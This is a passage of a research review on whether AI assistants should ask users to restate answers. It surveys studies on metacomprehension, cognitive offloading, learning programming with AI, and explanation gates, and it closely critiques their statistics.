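Here, *C* is the number of pairs of topics in which the topic a person rated higher also got the higher test score, and *D* is the number in which it got the lower score. Someone who overestimates every score by 20 points can still have a perfect gamma of 1, and will know which topic to study next.

Keith Thiede and Mary Anderson (2003) had students read several texts. Some summarised each text immediately, some summarised them only after reading the whole set, and others wrote no summaries. The students then rated their understanding of each text and took a test. Those who had summarised after a delay were much better at telling which texts they had understood. Summarising didn't raise test scores, so it helped students notice gaps in their understanding but didn't fill them.

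In a related experiment from the same year, students wrote down keywords for each text instead. Those who wrote them after a delay again judged their understanding more accurately. They then made better choices about what to reread and did better on a second test. Noticing a gap can lead to learning in this way, but it depends on the student going back to the text.

The usual explanation for why waiting helps is that people mistake still being able to repeat what they have just read for understanding it. An assistant that asks for a restatement immediately may leave users with the same false impression.

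Fukaya (2013) found that explaining something made people's judgements of their own understanding more accurate, while only expecting to have to explain it did not. Warning users that the assistant might ask them to restate an answer later therefore probably won't show them what they have missed.

*Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension* (Klopukh, 2026) found a similar split between learning and judgement using study guides written by ChatGPT. Participants reread a text, read a study guide, or filled in blanks in a study guide. Filling in blanks made people less overconfident and better at judging what they knew. It also helped them with test questions that matched the blanks, but their overall scores were no higher than those of people who reread the text.

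### Teach-back and readback

Teach-back is meant both to find gaps in understanding and to fill them. Richard Griffey and colleagues (2015) tested it in a randomised trial with emergency patients who had limited health literacy. Patients who restated their discharge instructions in their own words understood more about their medicines, self-care and follow-up than patients who got the standard instructions. But they didn't feel they understood more, and they were no more satisfied. The trial can't separate the effect of restating the instructions from that of hearing them again, so it's hard to know how much an assistant would achieve by asking users to restate an answer without explaining it again.

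The evidence that teach-back improves health is weaker. Dean Schillinger and colleagues (2003) recorded visits between doctors and patients with diabetes. The doctors checked patients' understanding of only 12% of new concepts. Patients whose doctors did check were more likely to have well-controlled blood sugar, but the doctors didn't choose at random which patients to check, and so few of them checked that the estimate is very imprecise. In a 2013 study of older people with heart failure, those who answered teach-back questions correctly were not reliably less likely to return to hospital within 30 days.

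Pilots also repeat instructions, but mainly to catch misheard numbers and runways. When an air traffic controller clears an aircraft to cross a runway or climb to a given altitude, the pilot reads the clearance back over the radio, and the controller listens for any difference. Pilots repeat the exact values in standard phrases because, if they used their own words, the controller would have to work out whether the new wording meant the same thing while other aircraft waited to speak.

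Repeating an instruction exactly can't show what a pilot thinks it means. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM crew waiting on the runway received a clearance for the route they would fly after departure, and the first officer read it back almost word for word. The clearance did not permit them to take off, but the captain was already starting to do so. In thick fog, and with part of the radio exchange blocked, the aircraft hit another jumbo jet on the runway, and 583 people died.

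An assistant should decide whether to ask for exact wording or the user's own words based on the mistake it is trying to catch. Before deleting a folder, it should ask the user to type the folder's exact name, because a paraphrase might not reveal that they chose the wrong one. To check whether the user knows what they will lose, it should ask them to explain that in their own words.

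## What do people fail to learn when an assistant gives them the answer?

Asking users to restate answers is only worthwhile if they fail to learn something when an assistant gives them the answer. Recent experiments suggest that this often happens, especially when AI does work people would otherwise have practised. But people can also learn more with AI than without it in the same amount of study time.

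### Offloading before chatbots

In 2011, the psychologists Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner reported that people remember information less well if they think they can look it up later. Participants who believed a computer would save trivia statements recalled fewer of them. They often remembered where the computer had saved a statement better than the statement itself.

The paper also reported that participants reacted more slowly to words such as "Google" after difficult trivia questions, suggesting that such questions make people think of computers. Colin Camerer and colleagues could not reproduce this result in 2018, when they repeated 21 social science experiments. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”* (2020) reported another failed replication, which had followed advice from the original researchers. The paper's separate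 finding about memory for saved facts has a better record. Schooler and Storm reproduced it, but only with participants who had already seen that the computer kept what it saved. Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, combined 35 studies and found that people who often search the internet process and remember information differently. People who already knew more seemed less affected.

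In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) asked 172 people to copy patterns. People could offload the work of remembering by looking back at the original. When the researchers made looking back harder, people did it less and performed worse on the task, but they remembered the patterns more accurately in a surprise test. In a later experiment, the researchers told people about the memory test and forced them to offload anyway, and the harm to memory almost disappeared. Offloading may do little damage when people are trying to learn.

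Offloading information can even help people learn. Storm and Stone found that people who saved one file before studying another remembered the new material better, possibly because they no longer had to keep the old material in mind. An assistant that asked users to restate everything could take this benefit away. But people tend to remember the saved material itself less well. In *Digital amnesia* (2026), people remembered artworks they had taken screenshots of much less well than artworks they had only looked at. According to *Get the unbalance right* (2026), people also offload more than they need to, and do it more if they have had the chance before.

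All of these experiments are about storing information. An assistant can also do the reasoning for its users, who may then miss practice at reasoning as well as the chance to memorise something.

### Learning a programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could use a chatbot that had access to their code and could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on concepts, reading code and finding errors, all of which people need to check AI-written code.

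The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than those without it, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The average programmer without AI therefore scored higher than about 77% of those who had it. Shen and Tamkin report the gap as 17%, which matches the averages of about 50% and 67% given in other accounts. However, 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%.

Programmers who used AI were not reliably faster on average, although all of them finished the second task and four of the 26 without AI did not. Some AI users spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the chatbot.

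The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more. If so, asking AI users to restate an answer could replace only part of what they missed, because explaining finished code doesn't give them practice in working out why their own code failed.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the chatbot.

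| How they used AI | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

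The highest-scoring group took the finished code first and worked to understand it afterwards, which is encouraging for restatement requests. But this group had only two people, who chose to work this way and may have been more curious or more able than the four who handed everything over to the assistant. They also asked their own questions, whereas a user who is asked to restate an answer may not care about it.

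Shen and Tamkin also gave people a reason to let the assistant do the work, by telling them to finish as fast as they could and paying everyone the same amount. People took the quiz right after the tasks, so the gap in scores could be larger or smaller a week later.

### Giving up sooner

AI help may also make people less willing to work on their own afterwards. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants answered questions with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After five to 12 questions, the AI disappeared without warning and participants answered three more by themselves. Each session took about 15 minutes or less. The table shows how participants did on the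 last three questions.

| Task | People analysed | Solved: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass this check by copying from the AI. The second experiment instead used a pretest without AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 to 6 percentage points, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance.

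In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but it had only three easy problems and people chose how to use the AI, so the groups may still have differed in ability or motivation.

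Lack of practice could explain much of the lower performance. By the end, people without AI had worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems, while people who asked for answers might have worked through hardly any. The AI may have kept them from improving without making them worse.

Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers in seconds come to expect them, so that working alone feels slower and harder. This is plausible, but participants could skip problems without losing pay, and no one knows whether the effect lasts more than a few minutes. If it does, users who have just had a series of quick answers may most need to think for themselves but be the least willing to restate an answer when the assistant asks.

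In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) studied ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students solve by manipulating a plot on the screen. In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning to solve word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3% among high school students and 9% among middle school students, with no detectable change among fifth graders.

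College students also seem to have retained less. On supervised tests, the odds that they answered a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. For example, students who used to get 60% of the problems right would now get about 53% right. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

It's hard to think of anything except AI that would make students appear better at word problems when unsupervised but worse when supervised. Still, the evidence on retention comes from only 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds of a correct answer could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. The records don't show who used AI. Because the retention data come from a separate placement test, Rismanchian and colleagues also can't show that the students who spent less time were the ones who remembered less. But in a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues, unrestricted access to GPT-4 during maths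 practice lowered later exam scores by 17%, which is consistent with the retention findings.

### Not understanding your own code

Programmers used to understand most of their own code because they had to write it. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether they still understand it when AI writes it.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only general examples of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code.

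Some of this loss matters less than the rest, because half of the questions asked students to recognise what was in their code, such as function names, which a programmer can easily look up. Students with the agent were also worse at saying what a piece of code was for, which is more worrying. They were not clearly worse at predicting how changes to the code would affect the website, though these questions may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

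The students then had to add new features with only the chatbot to help them. Both groups did about equally well. Those who had used the agent started with better code but understood it less, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. So a user who takes an assistant's work without understanding it can still do as well afterwards as someone who understood more, at least on a small project.

Students who had used the agent rated their own understanding lower but still preferred the agent. One student in the chatbot group wrote, "What's the point of learning all this when the AI can build it". Asking such users to restate an answer won't persuade them that understanding is worth having, and they may see it as one more delay.

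In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 students, academics and developers each wrote one short program alone and another with a chatbot, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in both programs and in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written alone, 80% in code they had produced with AI, and 66.9% in code they had never seen. Prompting the chatbot and checking its output seem to have given them some understanding, though less than writing the code themselves.

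AI cut the average writing time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15 and added only 30 seconds to the search for errors. Whether the time saved is worth the missed errors depends on how serious they are. Ten minutes is a lot to save on a short program, but a single missed error in a payment system could cost far more. The programs were very small, and participants expected the gap in understanding to grow in larger projects, which the experiment didn't test.

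Memory accounts for part of the difference. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% of the errors in the AI-assisted code. This advantage would presumably have shrunk after a few weeks. Participants who copied more of the chatbot's code, or pasted more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find each error. Here too, participants had chosen how to work, so the copying and pasting may not have caused the delay.

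Not every experiment has found that people understand code less well when they use AI. Oertel and colleagues cite one by Alakmeh and colleagues in which 21 participants understood code about equally well with and without it. An experiment that small could easily have missed a moderate difference.

A study of essay writing by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) is weaker evidence than the experiments on code. They used EEG, which records brain activity from the scalp, on 54 people as they wrote. Those who used ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity between brain regions and felt the least ownership of their essays. They also remained less engaged when they wrote without it in the last session, but only 18 people took part in that session. Weaker connectivity also doesn't show that people learned less, because one would expect less brain activity in someone who has ChatGPT do much of the writing.

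### When AI helps people learn

Contractor and Reyes (2026) found in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* that students learned more when they could use AI. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. Everyone got an introductory article and could search the web. About half could also use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and two-thirds of these students used the ChatGPT account they were given.

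On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students who had not had access to AI answered 56% of the questions correctly. Access to AI raised this by seven percentage points, or 0.28 standard deviations. A week later, everyone took another test and wrote a second essay, both without AI. Students who had had access to AI the week before scored four percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 50%, a difference of 0.21 standard deviations. Graders also rated their essays 0.24 standard deviations higher. These averages include students who had access to AI but didn't use it, so the benefit to those who did was probably larger, about 0.41 standard deviations at first and 0.30 after a week.

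The advantage after a week is less certain than the immediate one. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time on the second test and about 8% of the time on the essays.

More students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test, which Contractor and Reyes estimate accounts for about a fifth of the immediate gain. The gain fell to 0.15 standard deviations when they excluded students who admitted breaking the rules, but was 0.24 when they excluded only those supervisors had caught. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, so cheating on it can't explain the later advantage.

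Students with access to AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching, and they enjoyed the session more. Both groups studied for about 33 minutes on average. AI therefore seems to have helped students get more out of the same time, perhaps because they could ask about anything in the article they didn't understand.

Contractor and Reyes found a similar result when they pooled 14 other experiments in which people learned with AI and then took a test without it. The average gain was 0.19 standard deviations. However, many of these experiments used AI that the researchers had adapted for teaching, and in some, people could choose how long to study.

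Some evidence suggests that people also learn from AI assistance at work. Contractor and Reyes cite evidence that customer-support agents do, and an experiment in which adults with less education kept some of their gains on a later task without AI. In another experiment, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to learn from a good draft, while the junior ones could only accept it. If this is right, beginners need a restatement request more than experts do but are less able to answer it.

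### Why the results differ

One reason people learn less is that they spend less time on the work. Contractor and Reyes kept everyone in the room for the same session, so students had little reason to finish early. At home, a student can paste in a problem, copy the answer and stop working. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result doesn't mean wider use of AI will increase learning overall, since that depends on what students do with the time they save. They cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues (2026), in which the loss in exam scores among AI users was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as students without AI did just as well on exams.

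Spending less time on a task can't fully explain why people learn less with AI, because Shen and Tamkin's programmers learned less without reliably finishing sooner. People may instead be saving effort, spending just as long on a task but doing less of the thinking. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 1,237 people and 24 short tasks, such as naming Olympic medalists. People expected AI to save them more than a minute per task. It saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks and no detectable time on the easy ones, but it made the work feel easier.

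Learning depends more on whether the AI explains something or does the work. Contractor and Reyes read the students' conversations with ChatGPT. Of those who used it, 61% only worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations; 9% only had it do the work for them; and 27% did both. Students who had it do the work handed in essays that were 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but they scored slightly below that group on a test a week later. Students who had worked with ChatGPT still scored 0.24 standard deviations above the students without AI on that test.

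But 9% of the users is only about six people, and students again chose how to use the AI. The comparison is more convincing because Shen and Tamkin found similar results among programmers, as did Liu and colleagues among people who asked for hints. Steering people towards explanations also raised later scores in four of the six randomised experiments that Contractor and Reyes review.

Which parts of a task users need to do themselves depends on the skill they are trying to learn. A student who gets an explanation of gene editing for an essay still has to understand it and use it in their writing, but even a full explanation of a fraction problem takes away some of the student's practice at solving it.

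How much people learn may also depend on whether they expect a test and so try to learn. Contractor and Reyes told students at the start that they would have to demonstrate their understanding, and gave them lottery tickets for correct answers. Liu and colleagues removed the AI without warning. Balepur and colleagues and Oertel and colleagues didn't mention the questions about the code until people had finished writing it. The experiments on copying patterns suggest that expecting a test could make a large difference, since offloading did little harm to people who knew that a memory test was coming. None of these experiments with AI varied what people knew about the test, so we can only guess how much that explains their results.

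Several of the experiments are also small. The four on code had between 21 and 54 participants, so some differences between their results could be due to chance.

An assistant should probably rely more on the type of request than on the length or difficulty of the answer when deciding whether to ask for a restatement. Someone who has pasted in an exercise and copied the result is more likely to need one than someone who has asked three questions about why a method works, because asking those questions already involves much of the thinking that a restatement is meant to prompt. But a restatement alone may not be enough. A student who has copied the answer to a fraction problem also needs to solve the next one without help.

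## What happened when assistants made users explain answers back?

Few researchers have tested whether explaining an answer back makes up for what people miss when an assistant does the work. In three papers, users had to explain something that an AI system had just given them. One found a large benefit, but in the other two, most differences in test scores were small enough to be due to chance. A fourth paper tested a related idea, having users draft an answer before seeing the assistant's, but this didn't reliably help them remember what they wrote.

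### A gate in front of AI-written code

Sankaranarayanan found the large benefit in an autumn 2025 experiment with an explanation gate. The 78 participants, 53 undergraduates and 25 recent coding bootcamp graduates, knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, a popular toolkit for building web pages. They had up to 90 minutes to build an app in which students log in, browse courses, enrol, and see a warning if two courses clash.

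One group of 26 coded by hand, with the official documentation but no AI. Another 26 could ask Claude 3.5 Sonnet for code in a side panel and add it to their project with one click. The remaining 26 had the same assistant plus the gate, which worked as follows:

1. The participant asked Claude for code and clicked "Apply".
2. A plug-in blocked the change. It treated any sudden insertion of at least two lines or 50 characters as AI-written, and it undid attempts to get around the gate by editing the file directly.
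3. A window asked the participant to explain the code's causal logic and how it handles "state updates". These are changes to the data that the app keeps track of, such as the list of courses a student has joined.
4. A second model, GPT-4o, graded the explanation from 1 to 5.
5. If the score was below 3, GPT-4o asked two or three guiding questions and the participant had to try again. There was no limit on attempts, and the code went into the project only after an explanation scored at least 3.

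The grading scale adapts the SOLO taxonomy, which educators use to describe how well a student connects ideas.

| Score | What the explanation does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restates the code or misses the point | Clicking the button adds the course to the list |
| 2 | Picks out one relevant feature | A function sends the course's ID to the database and then changes the screen |
| 3 | Explains cause and effect | The code waits for the database to confirm before it updates the list, so the two can't disagree |
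| 4 | Starts to consider what could go wrong | An error check stops the screen from showing outdated data if the server fails, but the writer isn't sure about timeouts |
| 5 | Covers unusual cases and the general pattern | The code updates the screen at once and reverses the change if the request fails, so the data ends up consistent |

The example explanations that score 2 and 3 describe much the same steps, but the one that scores 3 also explains why the steps come in that order, which a participant can't get by reading the function names aloud.

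Participants met the gate 172 times, or between six and seven times each, and needed an average of 2.4 attempts to pass. About half the time, they passed on the second attempt, after one round of guiding questions. Sankaranarayanan reports that 62% of the rejected explanations merely repeated the prompt or variable names, but it is unclear how Sankaranarayanan determined this, because the plug-in recorded the length of each explanation but not its text.

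### Repairing the app without AI

After the building phase, Sankaranarayanan switched off the AI and planted a bug in each participant's app. The working version waited for the database to confirm an enrolment and undid the change on the screen if the request failed. The bug removed both steps, so a course could appear on a student's list and then vanish when they refreshed the page. Participants had 30 minutes to find the cause and fix it.

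| | Coded by hand | Free use of AI | AI with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average app score on automated checks | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Average building time | 88.4 min | 48.2 min | 64.6 min |
| Repaired the bug | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

The gate appears to have prevented most of the harm from using AI. Participants who had to explain Claude's code were 38 percentage points more likely to repair the bug than those who could simply apply it, and their apps were about as good. But with 26 people in each group, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The usual 95% confidence interval is

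16/26 − 6/26 ± 1.96 × √(0.615 × 0.385 / 26 + 0.231 × 0.769 / 26) = 0.385 ± 0.247,

or roughly 14 to 63 percentage points. A gate that helps one user in seven would be a very different product from one that helps three in five, and the experiment can't tell them apart.

The comparison with coding by hand is even less certain. The same calculation shows that gated participants could have been anywhere from 33 percentage points less likely to 18 points more likely than hand-coders to repair the bug. The hand-coders had also met only 42% of the app's requirements when their time ran out. Sankaranarayanan confirms that everyone in the two AI groups had a working enrolment feature before the bug was added, but doesn't say the same of the hand-coders, so some of them may have faced a harder repair.

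The paper reports a chi-squared value of 13.8 for the difference among the three groups, but its counts give about 12.7. The error doesn't matter much, because chance would still produce a difference this large only about twice in a thousand experiments.

A more serious problem is that the gate gave participants practice at exactly what the bug tested. Each time they added code, they were asked how it handled state updates, and the bug broke a state update by removing two steps, waiting for the database and reversing a failed change. The sample explanation that earns a 3 is about the first step, and the one that earns a 5 is about the second. By the time the bug appeared, participants had answered this question between six and seven times on average, with hints from GPT-4o when their explanations fell short, so they probably had a good idea of where to look.

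The result still has some value, since a good restatement request should draw attention to the part of an answer most likely to cause trouble. But an assistant usually doesn't know in advance which part that will be. A second bug in something the question didn't mention, such as the code that detects clashing courses, would have made the test more informative. If gated participants had done better on that too, it would suggest they understood their apps more generally.

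It's also hard to know which part of the gate helped. Sankaranarayanan says the gap in repairs "isolates" the gate as the cause, which is fair if "the gate" means everything that happened in the window. Participants had to stop, read the code, write an explanation, and usually answer questions about what they had missed. One said the gate "forced me to read the code". If the benefit came from reading, a window that just showed the code for two minutes might have worked nearly as well. Sankaranarayanan concedes that the interruption itself may have contributed.

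Some people question AI-written code without being made to explain it. Among participants with free use of AI, the six who repaired the bug had asked Claude an average of 4.2 questions about its code, such as why it had used a particular function, while the 20 who failed had asked an average of 0.4. In *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026), a student describes a stricter habit of rewriting AI-written code and making sure they understood it before using it. People who do this may have been better programmers to begin with, so their success doesn't show that asking questions helped. But it does suggest that making them stop to explain the code would add little.

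### The price of the gate

The gate added 16.4 minutes to the average building time, an increase of about a third. Participants typically spent about 14 minutes in the gate's window, or roughly two minutes each time it appeared. They still finished 24 minutes sooner than participants who coded by hand, and their apps were much more complete. For a beginner who wants to learn React, the extra time seems worthwhile. At two minutes each time, a professional who adds AI-written code 50 times a day would spend more than an hour and a half in the window and might learn very little.

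In a survey after the session, 72% of participants said they had at first found the gate "annoying" or "an obstacle". Of those who repaired the bug, 64% said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. Neither percentage matches a whole number of people out of the 26 in the group or the 16 who succeeded, perhaps because some people skipped the question. The 64% figure is encouraging, but it is also what we would expect if the gate's question gave away the bug's location.

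Sankaranarayanan combines the results into a measure of "epistemic debt", meaning the gap between what people have built and what they understand:

epistemic debt = average app score − percentage of people who repaired the bug

By this measure, the debt was 69.3 points (92.4 − 23.1) for participants with free use of AI, 27.6 (89.1 − 61.5) for those with the gate, and −4 (65.2 − 69.2) for hand-coders.

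The subtraction combines two largely unrelated quantities. An app's score is the percentage of 12 automated checks it passed, while the repair rate is the percentage of people who solved one particular problem. Both run from 0 to 100, but a point on one scale isn't equivalent to a point on the other. If the bug had been easy enough for 90% of the people with free use of AI to fix, their debt would have fallen from 69.3 to 2.4, even though they would have understood their apps no better.

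The formula also gives people a lower epistemic debt score if they build worse apps. Sankaranarayanan credits the gate with cutting epistemic debt by 41.7 points, but 3.3 of those points come from the gated participants' apps scoring lower. The repair rates alone are more useful than the debt scores.

### Restating explanations in a study tool

Eleftheriou and colleagues tested a much gentler request. They randomly assigned 85 people, mostly university students, to one of four versions of a chatbot. Participants used it to learn an academic concept, which took six to eight minutes, and to solve a puzzle about weighing coins on a balance, which took 10 to 15. Some did the puzzle first. After each task they rated their own understanding and answered an open question, which a researcher graded.

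In the restating version, the chatbot ended its explanations with "Explain what you understood from my response" and corrected any misunderstandings. The second version raised counterarguments, and the third gave hints but not the solution. The fourth answered questions normally, for comparison.

The table shows, in standard deviations, how much better participants with each version did on the graded questions than those with the ordinary chatbot. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the version had no effect. Eleftheriou and colleagues corrected it for making three comparisons on each task.

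| Version | Concept | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Restating | 0.74 (*p* = 0.07) | 0.70 (*p* = 0.10) |
| Counterarguments | 0.32 (*p* = 0.97) | 0.74 (*p* = 0.08) |
| Guided hints | 0.56 (*p* = 0.25) | 1.14 (*p* = 0.002) |

Restating therefore missed the usual threshold of 0.05 on both tasks. The results are still weak evidence that restating helps, because the estimated benefits are fairly large and both would have passed without the correction, with *p*-values of about 0.02 and 0.03. But with about 21 people per version, even an effect of this size is hard to distinguish from luck.

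Only guided hints produced a reliable benefit, and only on the puzzle. That makes sense, because participants with hints had to find much of the solution themselves, while those in the restating version could wait for the chatbot's solution and then describe it. But Eleftheriou and colleagues didn't compare hints directly with restating, so hints may not be better.

The paper's main claim for restating is that it brought people's confidence closest to what they knew. On the concept task, participants with the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 but scored 1.90 out of 3. Those who restated rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36. If we convert both measures to a 0-to-100 scale, the ordinary group's confidence exceeded its score by about 28 points and the restating group's by about 4.

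This result is promising, but there are reasons to be cautious. The conversion has the same weakness as the epistemic debt formula, since nobody knows what test score a rating of 4 out of 5 should correspond to. About two-thirds of the improvement comes from the restating group's higher scores, which may be due to chance. Eleftheriou and colleagues report no statistical test of whether the gap between confidence and knowledge differed between the versions. When they describe the ordinary group's overconfidence, they also compare its rating of 4.65 on the concept task with its score of 1.40 out of 4 on the puzzle, a different task.

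The ordinary chatbot also differed from the restating version in ways unrelated to restating. It gave one long, comprehensive answer, while the other versions kept to one or two paragraphs. One participant complained that it gave "too many details". Only the other versions had buttons that produced summaries and quizzes. Participants who restated may have learned more because they had less to read or because they quizzed themselves.

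Participants also explained something back only about once per task, with the chatbot's answer still on the screen. One described scrolling up to check it. At least two were unsure whether they had to respond, because the request appeared at the end of the chatbot's message and looked like part of the answer. A separate box for the reply would probably have avoided this.

The request doesn't seem to have burdened participants much, as ratings of workload, trust and user experience didn't differ reliably between the four versions. The effect on time is unclear. Eleftheriou and colleagues write that people who restated finished the concept task faster than those with the ordinary chatbot, which would be surprising given the extra turn. But in their results table, the difference in time has the same sign as differences in which the restating group had higher values, so these participants may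 have taken longer.

### Explaining code before or after seeing it

*Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared explaining with other ways of making people think about AI-written code. The researchers designed seven techniques and tested them in two experiments with 82 students from a university programming course. They used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, but the model's age matters less here because they prepared the code in advance and gave everyone the same correct solutions.

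The Explain-before-Usage technique was an early explanation gate. Students saw the finished code with an important part highlighted and had to answer a question about it in a sentence or two. They went through three to five such questions before they could use the code. A model scored each answer from 0 to 5 and gave feedback. After a third failed attempt at a question, the student saw the correct answer and moved on. Students could therefore use the code without ever giving an adequate explanation, unlike participants in Sankaranarayanan's experiment.

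Each student used one technique, or none, on four programming tasks and then did two similar tasks without AI. Those who had received only the code and an explanation of it scored 31.5% on the later tasks. The highest average, 58.3%, came from Lead-and-Reveal, in which students had to say what each step should do before they saw the line of code that did it. Students averaged 54.1% with two other techniques, putting scrambled lines of code in order and predicting the values of variables as the program ran.

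Explain-before-Usage was not among these three. Some students said it made them think harder and showed them where their logic was wrong. Others found that they had to explain lines whose purpose was obvious, and one said it helped them understand "just little bits" of the code. A student can explain five separate lines correctly and still not know how to write the program, so a question about how the parts work together would probably have been more useful.

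None of the techniques was reliably better than receiving the code with an explanation. Even the 27-point advantage of Lead-and-Reveal could be due to chance. Its *p*-value was 0.058, above the threshold of 0.007 after correcting for seven comparisons. With only ten or eleven students per technique, the true benefit could be anything from nothing to about 54 points. Kazemitabaar and colleagues calculated that they would have needed 153 students to have a good chance of detecting differences of the size they saw. The experiment therefore can't show that explaining code is useless, or even that it is worse than the techniques that ranked above it.

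The researchers revised two of the techniques for a second experiment so that both involved explaining. Lead-and-Reveal had used multiple-choice questions, but now students had to describe the next step in their own words before they saw the code. The researchers also combined Explain-before-Usage with the technique in which students predicted the values of variables, so students predicted a value and then explained the purpose of code already on the screen. The experiment roughly compares explaining before seeing an answer with explaining after, although the prediction task complicates the comparison.

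This time, 42 students used each technique on a different topic and received code without either technique on a third. After a 15-minute break, they filled in missing lines of similar programs without AI.

| | Score without AI | Time with the technique | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and explanation only | 57.6% | 7.8 min | 58.9 |
| Explain each step before seeing its code | 55.0% | 14.3 min | 59.6 |
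| Predict values, then explain visible code | 64.3% | 20.9 min | 67.1 |

The differences in scores could again be due to chance. Lead-and-Reveal, the most successful technique in the first experiment, now did slightly worse than no technique. Students practised on less material and took an easier kind of test this time, so this isn't a straightforward failure to repeat the earlier result. Still, it would be unwise to rely much on the 27-point advantage.

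Predicting and explaining took nearly three times as long as receiving the code, and students rated it as more work. If the seven-point difference in scores is real, it took 13 extra minutes on a single topic to achieve. Students might have done as well if the assistant had given them another example to study during that time.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues conclude that Lead-and-Reveal was nevertheless the best technique, because it made students' confidence match their ability more closely. After each topic, students rated how well they could write similar code without AI. With Lead-and-Reveal, the correlation between these ratings and their later scores was 0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.16 when students had only received the code and 0.15 when they had predicted and explained.

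The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Only the first of these correlations is statistically significant, but that doesn't mean it is significantly larger than the others, and a gap of 0.10 could easily be due to chance in a group of this size. The *p*-value of 0.017 also matches an analysis with 84 observations, two for each student, so the analysis appears to have treated each student's two test tasks as if they came from different people. With 42 observations, one for each student, a correlation of 0.26 would have a *p*-value of about 0.10.

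Two papers report that explaining answers back helped people judge what they knew, but neither shows it convincingly. The older psychological experiments on confidence still make the effect plausible, but the experiments with assistants add little to that evidence so far.

### Drafting a reply first

Chen and Gero tested six kinds of friction on 24 people. One kind, User Echo, asks users to draft an answer before they see the assistant's.

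Each participant wrote eight texts of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power and genetically modified crops. They wrote one with each of the six friction designs, one with an ordinary chatbot and one with no AI. After an interview and 50 easy sums to clear their short-term memory, they wrote down as much as they could remember of each text. Two researchers scored how much they remembered of each, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

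People remembered the texts they had written alone best, with an average score of 0.88, and those written with the ordinary chatbot worst, at 0.38. User Echo raised the average only to about 0.45, which was not a reliable improvement. The most effective friction was Elenchus, an interface in which the chatbot replied only with questions that challenged the user's thinking. The average with Elenchus was 0.78.

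Chen and Gero suggest that drafting didn't help because, once users had given their own view, the chatbot commented on the draft and wrote a fuller response that they could adopt. Elenchus, by contrast, left users to write the whole text. If this is right, people need to do something with the assistant's answer as well as contribute at the start. An assistant could ask users to draft an answer, show them its own, and then ask what they would change in their draft and why.

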